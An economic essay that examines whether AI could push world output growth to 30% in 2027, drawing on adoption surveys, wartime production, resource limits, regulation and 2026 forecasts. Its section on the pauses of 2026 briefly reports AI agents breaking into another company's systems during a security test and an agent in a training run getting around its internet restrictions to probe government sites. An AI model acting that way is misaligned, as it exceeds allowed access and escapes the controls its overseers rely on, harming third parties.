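A faster route would be to run existing factories and equipment for more hours. In Binder's data, American construction sites operate for about 40 hours a week and mines for about 46, out of a possible 168. Running continuously, the same equipment could in principle do about four times as much. Power plants already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week, so they could produce only 20% more, and electricity would soon run short if every other industry worked through the night.

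Running factories for longer hours also requires more materials, and people or robots to work the extra shifts. Before robots are ready, AI could help by planning maintenance, scheduling deliveries and telling inexperienced workers what to do next. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder counts closing the gap between average factories and the best ones as one way to raise growth. AI could close some of that gap by giving ordinary managers better advice, but an old factory may be less productive because its machines are worse.

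Wartime production shows how quickly industry can change what it makes. Denain and Rivière compare production growth before and after several sudden increases in demand.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 25% | 180% |
| American tanks, Second World War | 157% | 347% |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 32% | 91% |
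| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 0% | 70% |

Car factories mattered in the American expansion because they could switch to making military vehicles. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars, which suggests that existing car plants could start making robots in less than a year. But synthetic rubber, which had almost no existing industry to convert, took four years even with unlimited government money.

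When a factory switches from cars to tanks, the lost car production offsets some of the gain in total output. While American fighter production was almost tripling each year, the American economy as a whole never grew by more than 19% a year. The wartime record is therefore good evidence that robot production could grow very fast, but much weaker evidence that world output could.

### Energy, land and minerals

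Explosive growth would eventually strain natural resources. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of today's resources than the world has. Binder finds few absolute limits until the economy is several times its present size. Oil would run short first, since building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

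Factories take up little land. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 10 square kilometres. Solar power needs far more. At an average of 10 watts per square metre, solar farms would need about 350,000 square kilometres to generate as much electricity as the world now uses, which is roughly the area of Germany and less than 0.3% of the world's land.

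Iron and aluminium are abundant, but copper is harder to get. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder expects mining a tonne of copper to take twice as much equipment in an economy five times as large, and more than three times as much in one ten times as large. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the metal is bound within ordinary rock and becomes enormously more expensive to extract. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though motors and transformers made with it are about 30% larger. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly.

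These limits apply to a much larger economy than 2027's. In a single year, the limit is how much the mines can produce. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Expanding the world's buildings and machines by 30% in the same proportions would take another 240 million tonnes, more than ten years of production at the present rate. New mines usually take many years to open, far longer than the six-month average delay that Binder assumes for new structures. A 30% rise in output in 2027 would therefore have to come mostly from existing equipment.

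## Firms, laws and regulators as limits

Firms would have to work very differently to get 30% more output from existing equipment, and reorganising around a new technology takes them time. Laws add waiting periods or require a person to do part of the job. Governments and AI companies can also restrict AI itself by limiting training or withholding finished models from customers.

### How many firms use AI

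Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives 22% for the end of July, four points more than at the start of the year, and reports that businesses expected a further rise of three points within six months. At the pace of January to July, half of American firms would use AI by about 2030.

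The figures from before and after November 2025 are not comparable because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask about AI use "in producing goods or services" and now asks about use in any business function. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group reports that, under the old question, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Much of the apparent jump from 10% to 18% at the end of 2025 therefore comes from the new wording. Firms' short-term plans have been a good guide to their actual use. Early in 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that use in June was in line with this.

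AI adoption is higher when firms are weighted by their number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms had 32% of employees. Most adopters used AI narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2% of adopters had cut jobs because of it.

Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they reach different people. More than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the New York Fed's region use AI, up from 40% and 26% in 2025, though only a small share of their workers tend to use it (Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026)). Among small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% use AI, but only 18% of the users have fully built it into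 their operations (The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026)). Estimates of how many firms have tried AI vary widely, but the surveys fairly consistently show that few have reorganised around it.

### Where the gain is lost

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online in May and June 2026, including 595 at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Among respondents at organisations of that size, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilot projects had risen from 27% to 40% in a year. Of all respondents, 80% said AI made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

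Profit is an imperfect measure of the gains from AI. If every firm in an industry becomes more productive, competition can force them to pass the whole gain to customers as lower prices, so output rises while profits stay flat. A yes-or-no question also misses growth at firms that already said yes. Still, the share reporting a significant impact and at least 5% of profit from AI stayed at about 6%, so there is little sign of large gains accumulating among the top firms. Most likely, people save time on parts of their jobs, but their employers haven't yet changed the rest of the process to use that time.

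Software firms are further along than most in using AI, and their records show more precisely which steps take the most time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually checks before it goes in. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the paper treats the company's results as an upper bound for the industry.

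The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this rise would have happened anyway or came from changes that affected everyone, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of other developers at the company in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though both methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

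Human review did not keep up with the growth in code. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number of changes with a human comment therefore grew by only about two thirds. If the company had kept the share with a human comment at 39%, and its reviewers had commented on no more changes than they did, its total output of code changes would also have grown by about two thirds instead of tripling. Instead, it let AI do much of the reviewing, and the share of changes that its developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but it is little evidence about defects that take a year to appear.

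Across the industry, the gain shrinks again between writing code and releasing it to customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

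| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | × 2.8 |
| Pull requests | × 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | × 1.5 |
| Releases to users | × 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues then checked four large app marketplaces. Developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, most clearly in Apple's store and Google's Chrome store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or users need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit. McKinsey's survey gives some support for this, since 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with AI.

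Demirer and colleagues use the pattern in the table to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, a slightly tighter bottleneck than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. If that elasticity held between tasks across the whole economy and displaced workers stayed idle, AI would have to produce unlimited output in about 54% of tasks to raise total output by 30%. The estimate comes from one industry over a few years, which gave firms little time to move programmers from writing code to checking it, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

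Even if 30% more releases meant 30% more software of the same value, total output would rise by only 0.6%, because software is about 2% of American GDP.

### Electricity, computers and the dip before the gain

Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, as the economic historian Paul David (1990) points out. Use in homes and factories did not reach 50% until the 1920s, when it began to raise productivity growth. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it did not pay to scrap serviceable factories designed for water or steam power. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power round the building. The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could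 lay out the factory to suit the work.

Computers took less time, about 25 years. The memory chip and the microprocessor appeared around 1970, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. By then firms had reorganised work, trained staff and let more people make decisions. Generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. If its effects took as long as the computer's, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, they would show up in productivity statistics in the late 2040s. If they came three times as fast, they would show up in about 2031.

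Productivity can even fall before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, and it takes five of them off their jobs for two years to redesign the work around AI. Its output drops from $10 million to $9.5 million a year. In the third year the five return, everyone produces 15% more, and output reaches $11.5 million. The new routines and retraining are valuable, but accountants mostly do not count them as output, and they record the wages spent on them as a cost. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

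The third year in this example shows growth of 21%, although the firm has gained only 15% over three years, or less than 5% a year. If most firms in the world finished reorganising at the same time, recorded world growth could briefly look very high in the same way. The definition of explosive growth avoids this by measuring from the previous peak, which gives 15% here. Firms also start at different times, so some would be dipping while others recovered.

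Individual workers can slow down too. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the developers at He's company still needed practice. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. Even a firm that matched these gains from 1 January 2027 would produce well under twice its previous output over the full year.

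### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Owners waited for old factories to wear out before replacing them, whereas most offices can use AI on computers they already have. AI can also help with the reorganisation, by writing the software that connects a new tool to an old database or by training staff to use the tool. At He's company, the share of changes reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, so within months AI had relieved part of the bottleneck it had created.

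In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that firms would adopt AI much more easily once it could work like a remote employee. Firms have to rebuild their processes around a chatbot, but they already know how to hire someone and give them a login and access to files. He thought such a system might arrive before firms had finished installing weaker ones, which would make the economic effect rather sudden.

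The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. In their account, after a better model is invented, developers still have to build products from it, and people and institutions have to change their habits, which they do at their own speed. Where errors are dangerous, firms also have to learn from real use. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

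The evidence from 2026 fits the slower view better so far, but it mostly concerns AI that helps with tasks, so it is a weak test of what Aschenbrenner had in mind. At He's company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Most of the world's firms are more like the older projects, with equipment and procedures that accumulated over decades and were never fully documented. An AI employee would have to learn these as a new recruit does. Unlike a recruit, it could then share what it learned with all its copies, but only within firms that trusted it with their records.

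Lack of trust is a major reason firms don't adopt AI. Liberty Street Economics reports that more than a third of the non-adopters in the New York Fed's survey worried about privacy or security, and a similar share worried about accuracy. About a third lacked staff with the right skills. Cost was the least common reason, so cheaper AI would not persuade many of them. A more reliable model might, though it would first need a record of reliable work.

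### Drug approval and planning permission

Some delays come from rules with a fixed timetable. A drug that AI invents in 2027 will add nothing to that year's sales, because it must go through years of testing in people and then wait for the regulator's decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes two months to accept an application for a new kind of drug and then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority. A company that submitted its results on 1 January 2027 could expect an answer around the end of the year, or in September with priority.

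Covid showed how far governments can shorten this timetable. Pfizer and BioNTech first gave their vaccine to volunteers in April 2020, and the FDA authorised it in December. The companies ran stages of testing in parallel and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. But the two injections still came three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of observation after the second. Those twelve weeks or so were due to biology and caution, so no amount of intelligence would have removed them. A cancer drug meant to prolong life by several years takes much longer to test, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts survival.

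Planning permission delays construction in a similar way. In England, the public has at least 21 days to comment on an application, and the council has 13 weeks to decide on a major development, or 16 if it requires an environmental impact assessment. Applicants often agree to extensions. Opponents then have six weeks to challenge the decision in court. A developer who applied for a factory at the start of January 2027 could not be sure of permission until mid-May at the earliest. If construction took two years, as it does in most Western countries, the factory would open in 2029.

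AI could write the application in an afternoon and help the council assess it as quickly, which might save ten weeks, but the factory would still open in 2029. Even with no planning rules and the usual Chinese construction time of 10 to 12 months, it would open too late to add much to output in 2027. Federal approval in the US can take far longer than planning permission in England. A 2023 law limits the most thorough kind of environmental review to two years. Such delays would matter more over a decade of rapid growth, because an economy that doubled every year would outgrow its plans while waiting for permission to build.

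Officials can also pause grid approvals altogether, as Texas did for data centres in 2026. Developers can move to other states, where they need new permits, or generate their own electricity, though new gas turbines are scarce. Because large data centres take a year or more to build, a pause mostly reduces the computing power available from 2028 onwards. The effect in 2027 is smaller and mainly on construction.

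### Rules that keep people in the work

Legislators may also bar AI from some activities or require a person to supervise it, for example in courtrooms and hospitals. Where supervision is required, the limit on output depends on how much human time the law requires for each case. If a doctor now spends 30 minutes with each patient and the law lets AI do everything except a three-minute check, the same doctors can treat ten times as many people. They can treat only twice as many if the law requires 15 minutes.

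The task model from earlier gives a ceiling on how much the economy's output could rise if the law reserved some tasks for people and AI did unlimited amounts of everything else. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. Davidson's looser bottleneck would give higher ceilings.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Displaced workers can enter the reserved work | Displaced workers cannot enter it |
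|---|---|---|
| 10% | output × 27 | output × 2.7 |
| 50% | output × 2.7 | output × 1.3 |
| 80% | output × 1.4 | output × 1.1 |

Reserving a tenth of tasks for people would allow many years of explosive growth if those who lost other jobs could move into the protected ones. Licensing often prevents such moves by requiring years of training and exams, and the professions that win protection from AI may be the same ones that limit how many people join. If nobody could enter the reserved work, protecting half of all tasks would limit the total gain to about 35%, however good AI became. Laws that protect jobs would therefore restrain growth most when combined with laws that control who may do those jobs.

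### The pauses of 2026

AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

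A longer interruption began in September, after an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions on the 20th. OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

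Pauses of a few weeks make almost no difference to output by the end of 2027. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, losing two weeks leaves it about 7% lower at any later date. If AI would otherwise add one percentage point to world output over the year, a two-week delay to everything would reduce that gain by about 0.04 points. Even if world output were growing at 30% a year, the delay would lower its level at the end of the year by only about one point. The actual loss is smaller, because competitors kept working and most firms were not yet making full use of the models they had.

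An open-ended pause could matter more. If it delayed the release of a new generation of models by six months, firms that then needed ten months to benefit, as He's company did, would see most of the gain after 2027. But a pause by one developer would have this effect only if its rivals had no comparable models to sell.

### Whether regulation could prevent explosive growth

Governments could impose much longer delays. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is more feasible than it was before large models, because training the best AI takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. They suggest that governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 FLOP for some time. Courts could also interpret copyright so broadly that companies lost access to training data, and legislators could forbid AI in particular kinds of work. A serious, visible accident might create the political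 will for any of these measures.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such limits would have to last for decades, over most of the world, despite enormous incentives to break them. A country that allowed AI to do most work might become several times richer than one that did not, and better armed. Enforcement would also get harder every year. They cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a system that needed a hundred times the legal limit would fit under it in five to nine years, without counting cheaper chips. Since the human brain runs on very little energy, they see no reason in principle why training could not eventually become too small to detect. A limit on computation would slow these efficiency gains somewhat, because researchers find some of the best algorithms through large experiments.

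They prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons. Treaties have slowed the spread of these weapons but not stopped it. They consider the regulation of nuclear power a worse guide because less was at stake, though it has held that industry back for decades in some countries. They also cite England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. It banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but people smuggled out both from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws as futile.

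The English example does not fully support Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. England was using the machines as fast as it could while trying to keep them from other countries. Its failure shows that useful technology spreads across borders, but not that countries are unable to restrain their own use of it. Competition between countries also makes some rules much harder to keep than others. If a country forbids AI to design chips, its chip companies lose customers to foreign ones. If it requires a human nurse on every ward, its hospitals don't lose patients to foreign ones, so the rule can last as long as voters like it. Much of the physical and personal work in a modern economy is similarly sheltered from foreign competition, and it would limit output more and more as everything else became cheap.

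How hard states compete also depends on what they believe about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the conviction that AI will transform society itself creates the pressure to get there first. A government that expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity would see less to lose from a strict rule, but also less reason to impose one. AI companies face the same pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

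Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth. That is reasonable for a forecast that runs to 2100, because a government would have to keep its restrictions in place for decades. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a forecast for 2027, since even a rule that competition wore away after eighteen months would outlast the year.

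## Actual growth in 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

The world economy grew at an ordinary pace in 2026, and forecasters expect much the same in 2027. In October, the IMF forecast that growth would slip from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026 and recover to 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Goldman Sachs expects slightly less growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Goldman Sachs Projects Steady Global Economic Growth for Year 2027*. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* summarises the outlooks that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and others published in December.

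| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World, IMF | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| World, Goldman Sachs | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| United States, IMF | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| United States, Wall Street banks | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.5% |

The IMF and Goldman forecasts for world growth are closer than they look. The IMF's headline figure uses PPP weights, which raise the world growth rate, while Goldman's lower figures probably use market exchange rates.

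The main drag on growth in 2026 was the war in the Middle East, which raised the price of oil by about 41%. An IMF official told Reuters that growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down their oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand (*IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, The Straits Times). The forecast for 2027 assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates. The expected pickup therefore probably comes more from the end of the energy shock than from AI. If oil stayed above $130 a barrel through the first quarter, growth in 2027 would be half a percentage point lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

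The risks that these forecasters discuss are typically about half a percentage point. The IMF's forecast would have to be almost 20 points too low for the GATE model's default figure of 23% to come true.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew by 1.1% during the third quarter itself, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace lasted all year. Annual rates vary a lot between quarters. They rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

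The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. It later raised the figure, partly because it had new data on software prices (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). When statisticians conclude that software was cheaper than they had thought, the same spending counts as more real output. Another estimate is due on 23 December.

### What spending on AI adds to growth

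Nearly all of AI's measurable effect on output in 2026 came from building data centres and filling them with chips, not from higher productivity, which takes longer to appear.

American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the first estimate in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4%. But chip imports also surged, which reduced the effect of this investment on American GDP, and home building shrank by 3.3% as data centres competed with it for resources.

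Much of the benefit went to the countries that make the equipment. The IMF estimates that Taiwan and South Korea supplied almost two thirds of the additional trade in computing hardware, as reported in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. South Korea's exports in September were over 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

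Goldman Sachs estimates that the world will spend $1.1 trillion on AI investment in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027. It expects this spending to add 0.4 percentage points to world growth in 2027 and 0.6 points to American growth. These contributions are small relative to the spending because growth depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. If investment stayed at the same level every year, it would add nothing to growth, however large it was.

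The table shows how this works, using Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2027 and invented figures for 2028 and 2029. It assumes world output of $128 trillion in 2026, growing by 3% a year, and ignores price changes.

| Year | AI investment | Change from the year before | Direct effect on world growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | + $0.7 trillion | + 0.5 points |
| 2028 | $1.8 trillion | none | none |
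| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | − $0.7 trillion | − 0.5 points |

In 2028 AI investment is at its highest level but no longer adds to growth. In 2029 the world spends $1.1 trillion on AI, the same as in 2026, and growth falls by half a point. For AI investment to keep adding half a point to growth each year, it would have to reach about $4 trillion a year by 2030. Goldman's own estimate for 2027 is slightly lower than the one in the table, perhaps because some of the extra $700 billion will pay for higher prices, especially for memory chips, rather than more equipment.

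A longer forecast gives a similar result. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways, the electricity grid or the internet took. But if such spending rose from zero to 3.6% of GDP over seven years, it would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth, before subtracting imports.

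The Wall Street banks expect AI investment to keep rising in 2027 but more slowly than in 2026, which is one reason they expect US economic growth to slow. They also expect job growth to remain weak, partly because fewer immigrants are arriving, so most of the economic growth they forecast would have to come from higher output per worker. AI may contribute to that, but Goldman's chief US economist does not expect it to displace workers faster before 2028. The IMF said in October that it "remains to be seen" whether the boom will lead to faster productivity growth.

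### Estimates of AI's effect on productivity

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (June 2026) reviewed estimates of how much AI would raise yearly productivity growth. The lowest came from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The table also includes the Bank's own most optimistic scenario and its figures for two earlier technologies.

| Estimate | Addition to productivity growth, points a year | Extra output after ten years |
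|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Computers and the internet (historical) | 0.5 | 5% |
| Midpoint of published estimates | 0.6 | 6% |
| Electricity in Europe (historical) | 0.9 | 9% |
| Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs | about 1 | 10% |
| World Bank's transformative scenario | 1.9 | 21% |

In the transformative scenario, every country matches the fastest ten years of productivity growth any economy has achieved. The World Bank expects the world's potential growth, the fastest pace it can sustain without causing inflation, to average 2.2% a year in the 2020s. The scenario would add 1.9 points, bringing it to about 4%. That would make the 2030s the strongest decade since the 1970s, but growth would still be far below the explosive threshold.

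Most of these estimates start from the same simple calculation:

*extra output* ≈ *share of tasks that AI improves* × *saving on each task*

Economists then spread the gain over about ten years. In American studies, the share of tasks that AI improves ranges from 5% to 15%, with Acemoglu at the low end. If AI improves 5% of tasks and raises productivity by 0.7% in a decade, as he forecasts, it must save about 14% of the cost of each of those tasks. Other studies find much larger savings. In some experiments, workers produced 50% more with AI, so the same work took a third less time. The next table combines the low and high values.

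| | 14% saved on each task | 33% saved on each task |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves 5% of tasks | 0.07 points a year | 0.17 points a year |
| AI improves 15% of tasks | 0.21 points a year | 0.5 points a year |

The share of tasks and the saving per task matter about equally. Together they account for a sevenfold difference, but even the highest result is only half of Briggs and Kodnani's estimate. Getting to a full point requires AI to keep improving and to spread further through the economy.

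Even enormous savings on a fixed set of tasks would not cause explosive growth. Suppose AI did 15% of all tasks for free and the displaced workers moved to the rest. If the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, output would rise by 18%, or 1.6% a year over a decade. With Davidson's looser bottleneck (ρ = −0.5), it would rise by 63%, or 5% a year. Some models predict growth of 30% while Acemoglu expects almost none mainly because they differ in how many tasks AI takes over and how quickly, not because they differ in the size of the savings.

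The third assumption concerns whether AI also speeds up research. Most American studies treat the productivity gain as a one-time improvement, but if AI helps scientists and engineers make discoveries faster, the gains can continue. Over the next ten years, faster research matters less than the number of tasks, because discoveries also take time to reach production, but over several decades it could matter most.

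These assumptions reflect a disagreement about what AI will be able to do. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say that forecasts vary largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates cover only models of about GPT-4's generation. This is a serious weakness in a ten-year estimate, because AI has already advanced a long way since GPT-4. It matters less for 2027, when most firms will still be learning to use existing models.

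The optimistic estimates rely on experiments at firms that adopted AI early, and the World Bank warns that these results may not apply to everyone else.

Growth figures for 2026 can't show which estimate is right. The revision to third-quarter growth in the United States was 0.9 points at an annual rate, about as large as the yearly effect of AI that Briggs and Kodnani estimate. Distinguishing an effect of 0.07 points from one of 0.6 would take many years of data and a way to separate AI from everything else that affects productivity.

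### Predictions of double-digit growth

On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk wrote that double-digit growth was coming "within 12 to 18 months", which ForkLog takes to mean growth in American GDP. He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" was a proxy for economic growth, as he thought it should be. The window for the first prediction runs from 24 December 2026 to 24 June 2027.

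The prediction has not yet failed, but it is very unlikely to come true. An annual growth rate of 10% would require output to rise by 2.4% in a single quarter, more than twice the increase in the strong third quarter of 2026. None of the bank forecasts for full-year growth in 2027 is above 2.5%.

Musk did not say whether he meant growth over a full year or in one quarter at an annual rate. A single quarter of 10% growth after a slump would not be evidence of an AI boom. In the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first Covid lockdowns, the American economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30% but was still smaller than before the pandemic.

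Musk's reasoning about applied intelligence also fits poorly with recent growth. The total capacity of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, so it more than triples each year, while American output grew by about 2.6% in 2026. Musk could answer that people still supply most of the intelligence at work, so even a tripling of AI adds little to the total at first. If so, that is a reason to expect fast growth later than his first date.

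Other well-known predictions are for later years. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10% to 15% a year, which is a third to a half of the threshold for explosive growth. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Ordinary growth in 2027 would be compatible with all three predictions.

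The same is largely true of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, but robot factories don't expand vastly until 2028. GDP growth of 3% in 2027 would therefore not refute it. Whether AI had automated its own research by then would be a much better test.

Predictions by people who run or work for AI companies are better evidence about AI's abilities than about GDP. These people know more than most economists about which models are coming next, but they have no special knowledge of how fast hospitals and building firms change. They also benefit when investors expect rapid growth.

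### Signs that growth is about to accelerate

William Nordhaus's tests, which found no approaching explosion in American data in 2021 or when Trammell and Korinek updated them to 2025, look for changes that should come before one. If machines are becoming good substitutes for workers, three things should happen as machines get cheaper:

- Firms should spend a growing share of their money on computers and software.
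- Capital's share of national income should rise at the expense of wages.
- Productivity should grow faster each year.

The first two would be signs that the elasticity of substitution had risen above 1, so capital could drive growth without more workers. With an elasticity below 1, firms spend a smaller share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper.

The investment figures for 2026 are ambiguous evidence on the first test. Computer investment grew much faster than the economy, and Goldman's figures imply that AI investment will rise from about 0.9% of world output in 2026 to 1.4% in 2027. This would be a positive result if prices were falling, as the test assumes, but memory prices rose sharply in 2026. When something essential is scarce, buyers spend more on it because they cannot easily do without it, so high spending on chips may be a sign of a low elasticity, the opposite of what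 Nordhaus was looking for. The chip makers' large profits are also ambiguous, because they raise capital's share of income whether they come from automation or a shortage.

Growth is not steadily accelerating. World growth was lower in 2026 than in 2025, and the IMF's forecast for 2027 is slightly below the 2025 rate. One strong American quarter does not establish a trend, and real consumer spending hardly changed in October. A more convincing sign would be several years in which computing became cheaper, firms spent a growing share of their income on it, and output per worker rose faster each year.

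### What would happen if AI investment fell

The IMF had already warned in January 2026 that lower expectations of AI's effect on productivity could reduce investment and cause an abrupt fall in markets, a risk that the IMF described as spreading from AI companies to other firms. In October it worked through three scenarios, without saying which was most likely:

- AI raises productivity widely, and growth is strong while inflation stays under control.
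- AI works as hoped, but chip makers and other suppliers cannot keep up. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth slows for a time, before the productivity gains arrive.
- AI or its profits disappoint, investors lose confidence and share prices collapse.

World output would be 0.6% higher by 2029 in the most favourable case than in the main forecast, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over three years.

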